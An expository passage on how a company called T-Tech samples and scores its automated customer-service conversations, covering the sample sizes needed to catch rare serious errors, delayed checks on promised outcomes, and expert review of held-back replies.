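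T-Tech already does part of this. Each day, its quality department samples 400 conversations from each segment of traffic, including fully automated conversations, and scores them from 0 to 100. The developers chose 400 to estimate the average score to within about three points. However, an average can hide rare but serious failures. If 1% of conversations scored 0 instead of 100, the average would fall by only one point.

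Assessors need to count serious errors separately and use a larger sample. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would have to find no serious errors in about 3,000 conversations. A shop that wants this assurance for each topic would need about 3,000 conversations per topic.

Timing also limits what an assessor can check. An assessor who reads "Your refund will arrive by 17 March" on 12 March can check the reply against the rule but can't yet know the outcome. To learn it, the shop would have to look at the ledger again after the 17th and check whether the customer wrote back.

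The shop could randomly hold back 2% of the high-scoring replies for the expert to approve before they go out. These checks would protect some customers and give the critic new examples of its mistakes.

But each correction would also keep the error out of the rest of the conversation, so these checks can't show how the policy behaves after an error. To see that, assessors would have to read whole conversations in which nobody intervened, mark the first wrong reply, and count how many later replies repeated the mistake and how many corrected it. The customers will already have read the errors, so the shop would also need someone to contact them and correct what they were told.
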